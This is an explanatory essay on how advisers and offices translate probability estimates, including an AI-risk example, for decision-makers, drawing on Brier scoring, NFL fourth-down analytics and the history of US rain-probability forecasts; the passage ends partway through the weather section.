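# How intermediaries convey quantitative AI risk estimates to decision-makers

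## What a translator does between an estimate and a decision

A quantitative risk estimate gives the probability that some harmful event will happen, usually within a stated period. Researchers now produce such estimates for harms from artificial intelligence, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design. The people who make these estimates seldom have the power to act on them. An intermediary usually works between them and the decision-maker, and chooses the wording, shortens the text, adds a recommendation, or decides that the decision-maker doesn't need to see the estimate.

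A translator, or intermediary, is a person or office that turns a quantitative estimate into a form that a particular decision-maker can use. The decision-maker is whoever has authority to act on the estimate, such as a coach, an emergency manager, a minister or a legislator. Most translators don't have that title and do the work as part of another job, such as policy adviser or assistant coach.

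### From forecast to decision

Suppose a computer security specialist puts a 12% probability on a cyberattack, carried out mostly by AI agents (programs that pursue a task with little human direction), cutting off electricity to at least 100,000 homes in her country for more than a day within the next twelve months. This is a probability estimate, a number from 0% to 100% attached to an event. A year later, an observer could check whether the event happened. In fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting methods, Thomas Scherer calls such questions resolvable because they have clear, observable criteria and a deadline.

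A percentage can mean several things if the event it refers to isn't stated. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) illustrate this with a weather forecast in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. A 40% chance of rain may mean that rain fell on 40% of similar days in the past, that it will rain for about 40% of the day, or that it will rain on about 40% of the area. Under the last two interpretations, rain at some hour or in some place is close to certain. The same problem arises with AI harms on a larger scale. If each conversation with a chatbot had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a serious injury, independently of the others, and people held a billion conversations a year, the chance of at least one injury that year would be about 63%. A company could truthfully report either figure. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the interpretation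 that suits them, and the EU's AI Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies.

The specialist's estimate goes next to a colleague who writes the briefing. Wary of false precision, the colleague writes that there is "a distinct possibility" of AI-enabled attacks disrupting the power grid. This wording leaves out the hundred thousand homes, so a reader can't tell whether to expect a flicker in one suburb or a national emergency. It also leaves out the twelve-month period. A 12% chance each year, if it held steady, would come to about 72% over ten years, so a reader who assumes the wrong period can be wrong by a factor of six. The probability itself is missing too. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), an account of a conference panel, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an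 80% chance, a range that doesn't include the specialist's 12%.

Decision-makers can misread an estimate even when the translator keeps the number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models communicate risk, draws on earlier research to explain that numbers are precise but often misread by people with little training in them, while words are easier to understand but mean different things to different readers. Experienced institutions also cause misunderstandings. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top group of carcinogens in 2015, many people were alarmed, largely because the agency had not made clear that the group is based on whether a substance can cause cancer, not on how much it raises the risk. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example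 in which a government agency tells farmers that there is a 90% chance of rain in the coming week. The farmers take this to mean a lot of rain and spend money on unnecessary flood protection.

The briefing also leaves out how well supported the figure is. The specialist might have based the 12% on a long record of similar attacks or, more plausibly, on a handful of near misses and a good deal of judgment. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports some consensus among risk researchers that a probability should come with a statement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. For events that have never happened, the choice of method can determine the estimate. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an analyst who counts only past cases may put the probability at zero, while a Bayesian, who starts from a prior belief and adjusts it, will get a figure above zero from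 the same data.

Then someone decides whether the briefing goes forward. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by a former UK Treasury adviser who now directs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, says that if a submission to a secretary of state contains a raw percentage, the minister's private office or a senior official will probably send it back as too technical. This is one person's experience of one government, but it suggests that the colleague who replaced 12% with "a distinct possibility" may have been shrewd, since people word a briefing with the gatekeeper in mind.

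The minister who finally reads the briefing has a choice to make, though the colleague left it out. Say that she could pay this year for manual backup controls at the country's largest substations. Whether 12% is high or low depends on what the controls cost, what a day without power costs, and how much of that loss the controls would prevent. Without those figures she can worry or not worry, and little else. (A minister who has the figures and declines to pay has still used the estimate.)

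This link to a choice may never have existed, perhaps because the specialist picked her question for being interesting and easy to check. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (Stratman, Patel and Scannell, 2023), a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, describes a tension between forecasting questions that resolve quickly and cleanly and questions that matter to the organisation asking. The Swift Centre's director is harsher, complaining that forecasters give precise answers to questions decision-makers never asked.

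### Calibration and the Brier score

Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts, because one outcome can hardly show whether 12% was the right number. If the blackout happens, the specialist can fairly say that events with a 12% chance happen about one time in eight.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Stratman and colleagues give the example of a well-calibrated forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and sees rain on 70 of them. Experts are often poorly calibrated. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, reproduces data from Tetlock in which events that experts gave a 60% chance happened 40% of the time.

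However, calibration alone does not make a forecast useful for decisions. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who said 30% every morning would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Tetlock also requires resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

The Brier score depends on both. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with each outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

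Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is the outcome. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Take two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, who each judge the same four events:

| Event | Outcome | Anna | Anna's squared gap | Ben | Ben's squared gap |
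|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill passes | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Dockers strike | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| The central bank cuts rates | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| A minister resigns | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | | | **0.125** | | **0.25** |

Anna's squared gaps add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives 0.125. Ben's add up to 1.00, which gives 0.25. Ben was exactly right three times out of four, yet he did no better than someone who answered 50% to every question, who would also score 0.25. (Four events are far too few to rank real forecasters.)

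The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wanted a scoring rule that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. Squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome achieves this. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and announces q. Her expected score, where lower is better, is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She controls only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. If she believes the probability is 30%, announcing 30% gives her an expected score of 0.21, announcing 50% gives 0.25, and announcing 0% gives 0.30.

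Brier's original score adds the squared gap for rain to the squared gap for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the figures used here. The ten actual rain forecasts in his paper score 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. The forecasts' lower score shows that they did separate wet periods from dry ones.

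If a careless editor turns each of Anna's probabilities into a flat statement, so that 70% becomes "the bill will pass" and 40% becomes "the bank will not cut rates", her column becomes identical to Ben's. Readers then see a forecaster who scored 0.25, when she actually scored 0.125. If the editor writes "may" and "could" throughout, nobody can compute a score, and Stratman and colleagues note that forecasters can then easily recast their failures as successes.

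### Accuracy and usefulness

An estimate is accurate if the number is right and useful if it could change a decision. Brier recorded the old objection that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful. The meteorologist Allan Murphy later gave this distinction its standard terms in *What is a good forecast?* (1993), which distinguishes consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches what then happens) and value (decision-makers benefit from using it). Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote his view that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing users' decisions.

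A high-quality forecast can have little value for a decision, even when an official has checked its accuracy. In another hypothetical case from Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, an agriculture minister wants to help farmers choose dry days for the harvest, and picks a leading global weather model that scores well on rainfall in the minister's country. The model is good at telling light rain from heavy rain, but it also predicts drizzle on days that turn out dry, an error that hardly affects its overall score. As a result, it forecasts more than twice as many wet days as occur, leaving farmers few days to harvest. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues recommend naming the decision a forecast is meant to serve and testing the forecast for that decision.

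The right action also differs from person to person. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) considers a 30% chance that the first rains will be a false start to the monsoon. A farmer whose livelihood depends on the crop may reasonably wait, while a neighbour with a secure income outside farming may reasonably plant. A message without a probability, such as "the lasting rains are more than two weeks away", cannot serve both. The paper proves, within a formal model of such decisions, that a well-calibrated probability leads to better results than a yes-or-no message derived from it.

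A forecast must also add to what its recipient already knows. In one part of India, if the rains have not come by 26 June, the historical calendar alone gives them a 9% chance of starting in the following week, because in most years they would have started already. A calculation that accounts for the delay gives 42%. Farmers can see that their fields are dry, so a forecast that merely beats the calendar may be worse than their own guess. The team therefore blended its AI weather models with the second calculation before India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts to 38 million farmers in 2025.

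Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues propose to measure a forecast's value by whether people change their decisions after receiving it, because harvests and profits in a single season depend on too many other things. This measure works only if people understand the forecast, since the farmers who mistook a 90% chance of rain for a flood warning also changed their decisions.

Small gains in accuracy may do little to make a forecast more useful to a ministry. The Swift Centre's director thinks numbers help most when two people in the same meeting find their forecasts are 40 points apart, because they then have to explain their reasoning to each other. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, who spoke on the panel with Tetlock, wants researchers to start from the questions policymakers care about.

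### Three kinds of translator

One kind of translator is a domain insider who learns statistics. Del Harris, a basketball coach, told a conference in 2015 that when he was an assistant at one team, the analysts' work went to him rather than to the head coach, who "couldn't care less about that sort of thing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Your Company Needs Data Translators*, which tells the story, recommends insiders for many organisations, arguing that a coach can learn enough statistics more easily than a statistician can gain years of coaching experience. Its evidence comes from workshops and interviews with people in professional sport, and it does not compare teams that used such translators with teams that did not.

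Other translators are analysts who go to work directly with the decision-maker. Sig Mejdal, a self-described quant who was special assistant to the general manager of the Houston Astros baseball team, said of himself and his fellow analysts that "we have to change our language". An analyst in that position knows which event was estimated and how shaky the estimate is, and can say so when the question comes up. But he may lack standing with people who have spent their lives in the game.

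An office can also translate estimates by setting a standard format for everyone. In 2015 the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies recommended a fixed list of terms for expressing probability, which National Academies describes as a compromise between words and numbers. A standard reaches thousands of readers, more than any adviser could help individually. But the office cannot ask about each reader the question that MIT Sloan Management Review wants every translator to ask: "How does this data help the person I'm speaking to?"

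### Two claims to test

Advocates of translators claim that such people and offices made quantitative tools usable in other fields, mainly citing sport, weather forecasting and intelligence analysis. Finding a translator wherever a tool caught on is not enough to support this claim, because the tool may have improved or a senior figure may have insisted on it. Wider use also need not mean better decisions. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that there are hardly any cases in which forecasting led to a demonstrably better decision.

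The economist Robin Hanson doubts that better presentation would help much. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he argues that managers and officials put accuracy second to their agendas, meaning the aims they already hold, from policy goals and party interests to their careers and avoiding blame. People claim to want better forecasts, he told the Boston Globe in an article that *Heads In The Sand* quotes, "but often we have other agendas". Hanson had tried to sell companies internal prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price serves as a probability. The companies usually accepted that the markets were cheap and more accurate, but usually weren't interested. Among other reasons, he suggests that a manager who has built a coalition behind a project does not want a late forecast to break it up, and that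 if the project fails, nobody in charge wants a record showing that respected colleagues expected it to.

Hanson's evidence is mostly his own experience as a seller, and it also fits the account in which poor translation is the main obstacle. A company that turns down a prediction market may be avoiding accountability, or it may not know which of its decisions the price would inform. The same is true of governments, some of which have tried such markets and closed them. How officials treat unwelcome estimates would distinguish the two accounts. If poor translation is the main obstacle, officials should make some use of a clear estimate that bears on their decision, even when it cuts against what they want. If agendas come first, they will use the estimates that suit them, however badly presented, and a skilled translator may only help them find those estimates more easily.

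## Sport: putting an analyst beside the coach

Sig Mejdal reckons he was the fourth analyst in professional baseball when the St. Louis Cardinals hired him in 2005. He told Feinsand in *Sig Mejdal* (2022) that there were close to 500 by 2022. The analysts advised scouts and coaches who had built careers on judging players by eye, many of whom didn't want the help. MIT Sloan Management Review calls the distance between the two groups the "interpretation gap". It attributes the hostility largely to ignorance or fear among executives, but it also faults analysts for "data hubris", the belief that statistics can replace what a coach sees every day in practice.

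### Mejdal, Harris and Petriello

Mejdal came to baseball from NASA, where he had studied how lack of sleep affects performance and where a sound analysis usually settled the matter. He says he treated scouts "as if they were NASA scientists or university professors", and it went badly. His work was harder because his boss, Jeff Luhnow, was an outsider whom the Cardinals' owner had put in charge of scouting, a job other people had worked towards for their whole careers.

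By 2017 both men were at the Houston Astros, with Luhnow as general manager. Luhnow worried about an "ivory tower effect", in which ideas that look excellent at headquarters run into problems on the field. He sent Mejdal to coach for the summer with the Tri-City ValleyCats, at the lowest level of the minor leagues, where clubs train young players. A New York Times report republished by Pulse describes Mejdal coaching at first base, throwing batting practice and riding the team buses. At least five times a game, the manager, Morgan Ensberg, asked him how he read the numbers, then asked the hitting and pitching coaches before deciding. Players also asked Mejdal about their own performance.

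The ValleyCats won 34 games and lost 39, which hardly matters for a team that exists to develop players. Ensberg's habit of asking is better evidence that the arrangement worked, though the club that had sent Mejdal also employed Ensberg, so he had reason to be welcoming.

Del Harris worked between analysts and coaches from the coaching side. He was an assistant basketball coach who received the numbers because his head coach had no interest in them. He explained them to the coaching staff and helped the analysts understand the coaches. An insider like Harris has years of experience and what MIT Sloan Management Review calls "street cred" with the people he advises. He needs that credibility because the job includes telling executives things they don't want to hear and speaking up in meetings uninvited.

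Mejdal is a partial counterexample. He came from the analysts' side and earned a place beside the manager, but by then he had been in baseball for twelve years. The case for insiders also leaves out the risk that an insider tends to share the habits of the people he advises, and in American football one of those habits turned out to be the mistake. The article also recommends asking sceptical decision-makers questions so that they reach the answer "ostensibly by themselves", but this would work just as well if the answer were wrong.

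Mike Petriello, Major League Baseball's director of stats and research, explains statistics to people who make no decisions on the field. He is a history graduate and former blogger, and in Boston University's *Baseball's Data Revolution* he sums up his job in one word, "translator". The league's tracking system, Statcast, records details such as the angle of the bat's path as it meets the ball. Petriello and his colleagues decide whether to express a new measure as a percentage, a time or a distance, and he then writes an introduction to it with video clips. He also sends a weekly packet to an ESPN Radio commentator, who explains the measures to listeners. These explanations might affect coaches indirectly, because commentators and fans do much of the blaming when a decision goes wrong.

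### The fourth-down calculation

In American football, the team with the ball has four plays, called downs, in which to advance 10 yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more. If it is still short after three, its coach has a choice on the fourth. He can "go for it" by running an ordinary play, but if that falls short, the opponent takes the ball where the play ended. He can punt, which means kicking the ball away so that the opponent starts farther back. Close enough to the opponent's goal, he can instead try a field goal, a kick between the posts worth three points. (A touchdown, for carrying or catching the ball over the goal line, is worth about seven.)

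Suppose the choice is between going for it and punting. Let p be the chance that the play succeeds, and let W be the team's chance of winning the game after each result. Going for it gives an overall chance of winning of p × W_success + (1 − p) × W_fail. This is higher than W_punt when

p > (W_punt − W_fail) / (W_success − W_fail)

Suppose the team would have a 0.50 chance of winning after a punt, 0.44 after a failed attempt and 0.62 after a successful one. The coach risks 6 percentage points to gain 12, so the break-even probability is 0.06 / 0.18, or one third. The attempt is a better choice than the punt if its chance of success is higher than that.

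A coach has only seconds to choose, so analysts do the calculation before the game and print the answers. The table below shows the answers for the invented figures above and for a second case, in which a better punter raises W_punt to 0.53 and the break-even to one half. The success rates are real third-down averages from Romer's *Do Firms Maximize?* (2005).

| Yards needed | Chance of success | Chance of winning after going for it | Chart if a punt leaves 50% | Chart if a punt leaves 53% |
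|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 55.5% | Go | Go |
| 5 | 44% | 51.9% | Go | Kick |
| 10 | 34% | 50.1% | Go | Kick |

On the sideline, an assistant uses only the last two columns, finding the row for the yards needed, reading "go" or "kick", and telling the coach. College coaches call their version "the book". CBS Sports' *No punt intended* describes the University of Texas's as a 63-page binder of coloured boxes, green for going for it and red for kicking. Its inventor, Michael McRoberts, was a credit bureau consultant who began with a spreadsheet after a coach's punt annoyed him. His company now advises 104 of the 136 colleges in the top division.

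A lookup chart is quick to read because it leaves out how much better the recommended choice is. In the fourth column, the coach sees "go" at both 10 yards and 1 yard, although going for it adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of winning in the first case and more than five points in the second. The estimates behind the chart are also uncertain, and changing one of them by three points reversed two of the three recommendations. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found fourth-down models overconfident and somewhat too aggressive. One reason is that the records round distances to whole yards, so "one yard to go" can mean two inches or 71 inches.

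Some teams in the National Football League (NFL) have a game management coordinator who advises on such choices. The Los Angeles Rams' coordinator, Dan Shamash, works with the team's analysts on fourth-down models and game plans. The head coach, Sean McVay, often follows the resulting advice but overrides it when he has a strong feeling. During games, Green Bay's head coach switches between five headset channels, which connect him to the quarterback, three senior coaches and a game manager (Lethbridge Herald, 2025).

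### What coaches did with the advice

Romer, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied whether competition forces organisations to make good decisions. NFL teams seemed likely to make them, since head coaches earned about $3 million a year, more than a fifth lost or left their jobs each year, and anyone could copy a rival's tactics. He used only the first quarters of 732 games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons, when the score and the clock matter least.

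He first estimated the value, in points, of starting a new set of downs at each place on the field. That value is the points a team can expect to score next plus the value of the situation that follows, in which the opponent may have the ball, and so on through the game. The estimate was about zero at 15 yards from a team's own goal line and rose by a point for roughly every 18 yards beyond that. He then valued kicks by their actual results. Coaches went for it on fourth down too rarely to provide enough cases, so he used third-down plays instead.

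A team at midfield that needs three or four yards does slightly better by going for it than by punting. If it goes for it, each side has about an even chance of ending up with the ball, but the team gains about six yards on average and so comes out slightly ahead. If it punts, the opponent starts about 14 yards from its own goal line, where the two sides are roughly level.

Romer counted 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and teams kicked on 959 of them. They went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 fourth downs on which kicking was better. In one common situation, with a yard to go and 35 to 40 yards from the opponent's goal line, he estimated the chance of winning at 51% after a punt, 57% after a successful attempt and 47% after a failed one. Going for it was therefore the better choice if it succeeded more than 40% of the time. Teams succeeded on 64% of such attempts,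 yet they kicked about half the time.

Coaches know things that averages leave out, such as the weather and the strength of the opposing defence. If that knowledge explained their caution, the few fourth-down attempts they made should have gone unusually well, because they would have been picking the best moments. But Romer found that these attempts went about as well as third-down plays. The mistake made little difference in any single game, though. He estimated that better choices would win a team slightly more than one extra game every three seasons.

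Yam and Lopez (2019), in *What was lost?*, reached a similar figure with a different method. They took fourth downs from 2004 to 2016 on which a simple model recommended going for it, and paired each kick with a similar play on which a team went for it. The two plays had to match on yards needed and be close on time left, the chance of winning before the play and the estimated likelihood that a coach would go for it. They matched plays this way because teams that go for it are usually losing and often weaker, so comparing them directly with teams that kicked would mislead. In one pair, Atlanta punted and its chance of winning fell by 2.4 percentage points, while New England went for it in much the same position, succeeded, and gained 8.5.

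Across 7,698 pairs, going for it was better by 1.9 percentage points on average. That comes to about 0.4 wins per team per year, assuming only one team changed its strategy. The method cannot correct for anything the records omit, such as an injury that only the coach knew about. But it uses different years and assumptions from Romer's, so their agreement makes either estimate hard to dismiss.

The advice had no visible effect for years. The average team went for it 15.1 times in the 2001 season, before Romer circulated his paper, and 14.5 times in 2005, according to ESPN's *If I Only Had The Nerve*. Yam and Lopez found no upward trend by 2016 either.

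### Fear of blame

When a reporter showed Romer's paper to Bill Cowher, then head coach of the Pittsburgh Steelers, he said that the one time a fourth-down attempt fails could cost the team a game, and "that's the thing a head coach has to live with ...". People tend to blame the players when a team punts and loses, but the coach when a fourth-down attempt fails.

In the ESPN essay, Michael Lewis, who wrote *Moneyball* about statistics in baseball, argues that coaches understood Romer. He thinks they cared most about the opinion of other coaches, whose goodwill they needed to stay employed in football. A coach who went for it far more often than his peers would be publicly telling them that they were doing it wrong. Lewis considers this the most likely explanation but has no data for it. Better evidence comes from college football, where Owens and Roach found that coaches grew more cautious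 as they became more likely to be fired, in a study cited by Yam and Lopez.

The fourth-down formula can include blame. Suppose the coach in the invented example counts each point lost through a failed attempt as three points, because he will take the criticism. He now compares a gain of 12 with a loss of 18, and his break-even rises from 33% to 60%. Romer calculated that a coach would need a weight of roughly three to be indifferent in the 51% case above. A chart showing the true break-even would not persuade this coach, because he and the analyst want different things.

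Sandholtz and colleagues tried to measure coaches' caution by assuming that every decision from 2014 to 2022 was right by the coach's own standards, and working backwards to those standards. In their model, a coach judges an option by a chosen point in the range of possible results, such as the level that the outcome will fall below only one time in five, rather than by the average. With four yards to go at the 38-yard line, a coach who looks at poor outcomes will punt, one who looks at somewhat better outcomes will try a field goal, and one who looks at good outcomes will go for it.

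The coaches' choices were consistent with a focus on poor outcomes. Coaches were bolder in the opponent's half, and they became bolder over the nine seasons. In *Risk it or kick it?*, a summary from his university, BYU, Sandholtz links their caution to reputation and to how owners, managers and fans see them. His method can't confirm this, because a coach who underestimated his team's chance of success would have made the same choices.

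### Why coaches changed

Coaches did eventually start going for it more often on fourth down. The team figures in the league's table, *2025 NFL offense downs stats by Team*, add up to 886 fourth-down attempts in the 2025 regular season. Earlier totals come from Fox Sports' *Why NFL Offenses Are Going For It on Fourth Down* (2025) and, for 2019, from NBC Sports' *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020). The third column adjusts for the longer season since 2021.

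| Season | Attempts | Attempts per team per game | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 456 | 0.89 | 48% |
| 2014 | 451 | 0.88 | 46% |
| 2019 | 609 | 1.19 | 45% |
| 2024 | 766 | 1.41 | 57% |
| 2025 | 886 | 1.63 | 55% |

Totals depend partly on how many fourth downs arise, but rates for particular situations rose too. With one yard to go, teams went for it less than half the time in 2017 and 69% of the time early in the 2020 season. *Going for it on Fourth Down Becoming the New Norm* (NFL Football Operations, 2020) reports that in 2019, excluding the most critical moments of games, teams went for it on 26.2% of fourth downs with five yards or fewer to go, the highest rate in at least two decades. Coaches have remained bold in the current season. In October 2026, *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down* (Smith, 2026) reported that Detroit's coach had gone for it late in a game from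 just 24 yards in front of his own goal line, and that Chicago's coach was going for it even more often.

In 2005, Romer proposed a way to test why coaches kicked. If they disliked the risk, their behaviour would not change, but if they were making a mistake, more data and computing power would gradually correct it. The rise seems to favour the second explanation. However, a coach who cares only about blame would also change once enough of his peers went for it, because he would then have to defend punting.

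The timing counts against the simple claim that translators brought the change about. In 2013 The New York Times launched a "4th Down Bot", which published a recommendation for each fourth down during games, and McRoberts began offering his book to college and NFL teams. Plain advice was now available, but NFL coaches went on kicking for at least three more seasons. Translators who work inside a team may still have made a difference, because a coach has more reason to listen to a trusted colleague on the headset than to a newspaper's bot.

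The Rams are the most detailed case of that kind. From 2017 to 2024 they were the most cautious team in the league by one widely used model, going for it on fourth down less than 30% of the time when doing so would have raised their chance of winning by at least one percentage point. In 2025 they went for it just under 60% of the time in those situations. The Los Angeles Rams' *Why Sean McVay has been more aggressive than ever on fourth downs* credits the change partly to the game management coordinators the team hired for 2024 and 2025, and McVay praises Shamash.

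But McVay had been going for it more often in nearly every season before either coordinator arrived. The Rams ranked only thirteenth even at 60%, which means much of the league had also become more aggressive. McVay said keeping up with other teams was part of his reasoning, since "you don't want to be behind the curve." A fair test would compare teams that hired a coordinator with similar teams that had not yet hired one, but none of these studies does this.

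Imitation fits the timing better. Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* dates the shift to 2017, when the Philadelphia Eagles won the championship with an aggressive approach. Similarly, McRoberts says few college coaches took him seriously until Troy University became his first client and did well, and that others became willing to consider going for it when they saw their peers do it against them. Top-division college teams went for it on 20.0% of fourth downs in 2016 and 25.4% in 2024, while the analysis in the book hardly changed.

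Competition alone cannot explain the timing, since NFL teams were competing just as hard during the years Romer studied. Nor can turnover of coaches, which was already above 20% a year, and McVay changed his approach without losing his job. Owners clearly mattered in baseball, where one hired Luhnow against the wishes of his own front office, but Lewis describes football owners as indifferent to the details of strategy. Recent rule changes let teams start closer to the opponent's goal after kickoffs, which may have added some attempts since 2024 but can't explain the rise by 2019.

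Better play on fourth down is also a weak explanation. Fox Sports reports that teams with one yard to go in the opponent's half succeeded 64% of the time in 2014 and 72% in 2024. The 2014 rate was already far above the break-even success rate that Romer's figures imply.

The most likely explanation is that a few successful teams made going for it on fourth down respectable, and charts and coordinators then made it easy. They may also have made it less risky for a coach's reputation. When Texas failed on a fourth down in its 2025 opener, its coach, Steve Sarkisian, said that he had already planned to go for it and that the chart had "reaffirmed" the choice. The chart didn't change his decision, but it gave him an answer for his critics, and a coach who expects to have such an answer can take more risks.

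### Agreed goals, quick feedback and repetition

Coaches, owners and fans all say they want to win, so an analyst can express every option as a chance of winning. Ministers have no common measure like this. In the earlier example of a 12% chance of a blackout, officials could accept the figure and still disagree about how much public money is worth spending to avoid a day without power.

A coach also learns within seconds whether a play worked, and the league produces thousands of fourth downs a year. That volume allowed Yam and Lopez to find more than 7,000 matched pairs. Nobody could do the same for decisions about protecting a power grid from AI-enabled attacks. A minister may decide on backup controls only once, and if no blackout follows, she won't know whether the controls prevented one or were never needed.

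Even in sport, feedback can mislead the person who receives it. Sam Pittman, the coach at Arkansas, relied heavily on the book in 2022, when his team succeeded on 45% of its fourth downs, and then stopped using it. A college team goes for it only twenty-odd times a season, which is too few to tell a 45% success rate from 55%, and even 45% may be well above the rate needed to break even. Researchers could correct for the small sample by pooling the whole league's plays. Carter and Machol did an early version of that work in 1978 and concluded that teams kicked too many field goals, but NFL coaches didn't begin to act on that conclusion for almost forty years.

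## Weather: turning a probability into a threshold for action

Weather forecasters serve people with different needs. A shower that ruins a builder's fresh concrete may help a nearby farmer. In 1965 the US National Weather Service, then called the Weather Bureau, began giving everyone the same probability of rain and leaving them to decide what to do about it. More recently, it has been placing staff alongside public officials to help them decide.

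### How rain probabilities became routine

By about 1909, meteorologists had begun trying to quantify the uncertainty in their forecasts, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984). But forecasters still told the public that it would rain or that it wouldn't, sometimes with a hedge such as "a slight chance of rain today". In 1955 the Travelers Weather Service, a private forecaster in Hartford, Connecticut, began issuing rain probabilities. Government forecasters were issuing them in Los Angeles by 1956 and in San Francisco by 1957, according to Winkler and Murphy's *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1975).

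In 1965 the service extended the practice to the whole country, adding a line such as "the probability of precipitation today is 30%" to its public forecasts. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, reported that some forecasters and some of the public resisted at first, but judged that within a decade both groups had come to see the probabilities as an important part of the forecast. Murphy and Winkler advocated the programme, but they could also cite other people's research, including a 1971 report by the telephone company AT&T.

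Rain probabilities were easier to introduce than fourth-down advice. The Weather Service alone wrote the government's public forecasts, so it could decide to include a number. Listeners could use the number or ignore it, and few risked their jobs either way. The agency was the kind of translator that sets one format for everybody, and it could require its own staff to use that format.

The service had less control over how its forecasters chose the probability. In May and June 1972, Murphy and Winkler sent a questionnaire to 1,015 of them and received 689 replies. *Probability Forecasts* (1974) reports that about half of the respondents were influenced by how they thought the public interpreted the probabilities. Some moved their forecasts towards a flat yes or no, and others towards the usual frequency of rain for the time of year.

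Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% but announces 90%, so that people will take an umbrella. That worsens her expected Brier score, and her listeners can't correct for the change, because a colleague with the same belief might have announced 50%. (Some forecasters have overstated the chance of rain as a deliberate policy, which is a different matter from guessing at how the public will react.)

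Murphy and Winkler recommended training forecasters in probability and printing a free brochure for the public and journalists. They also wanted forecasters to work in probabilities throughout and convert them into flat statements only at the end, if necessary. That would keep the estimate separate from the message, so someone could still score the estimate later.

### What has a 30% chance of happening

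The official definition of a rain probability was narrower than most listeners would guess. It referred to at least 0.01 inches of rain, or the equivalent in snow, falling at a given point during the forecast period, averaged over all the points in the forecast area. If the area has K points and pᵢ is the chance of rain at point i, the forecast is

p̄ = (1/K) × Σ pᵢ

The official forecast is easy to confuse with the area probability, which is the chance that rain falls anywhere in the area. The area probability can never be lower than the chance at the point most likely to get rain, and it can be far higher than the average chance across the area. If a forecaster is certain that the western half of a city will get rain and the eastern half will stay dry, the official forecast is 50% and the area probability is 100%. If one large storm has an even chance of soaking the whole city or missing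 it, both are 50%.

The other quantity is the expected coverage, the share of the area that will get wet on average. It always equals the official probability, because both are the average chance of rain across all points in the area. A listener who takes 30% to mean expected coverage therefore has the right number, and is wrong only if they conclude that rain is certain to fall on 30% of the city.

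The forecasters also disagreed about the definition. In the 1972 survey, 40.1% preferred the official one, 35.6% preferred the area probability and 14.5% preferred the expected coverage. Some said they prepared forecasts using definitions other than the official one, so the same "30%" could describe different events in different cities, or on different shifts in the same office.

An experiment in St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73 tested how much this mattered. Each time one of 14 forecasters was on public forecasting duty, he estimated the average chance of rain in the metropolitan area, the chance at each of five rain gauges, the chance of rain somewhere in the area (the area probability) and the expected coverage. The researchers checked 771 sets of forecasts against readings from 20 gauges. The forecasts for points and for coverage were accurate and consistent with one another, but the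 area probabilities were much too low on average. Murphy and Winkler found that on 89% of occasions the forecaster set the area probability equal to the highest of his five point probabilities. On about 8% he set it lower, even though rain somewhere in the area must be at least as likely as rain at any one point.

These forecasters had years of practice at estimating the chance of rain at a point but little at estimating the chance of rain somewhere in the city. So a forecaster with a good record would have given a poor answer to a mayor who asked whether it would rain anywhere in St. Louis. An intermediary can cause the same error with an edit that seems purely stylistic. Changing "at any given point" to "in the city" changes the event being forecast, so the old number no longer applies.

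Critics of the programme had long objected that ordinary people don't understand probabilities. Murphy and Winkler studied this in 1980 with the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*. They gave residents of Eugene, Oregon, a questionnaire designed to distinguish misunderstanding the probability from misunderstanding the event. Respondents had a reasonable grasp of what a 30% chance is, but many misunderstood which event the forecast was assigning that chance to.

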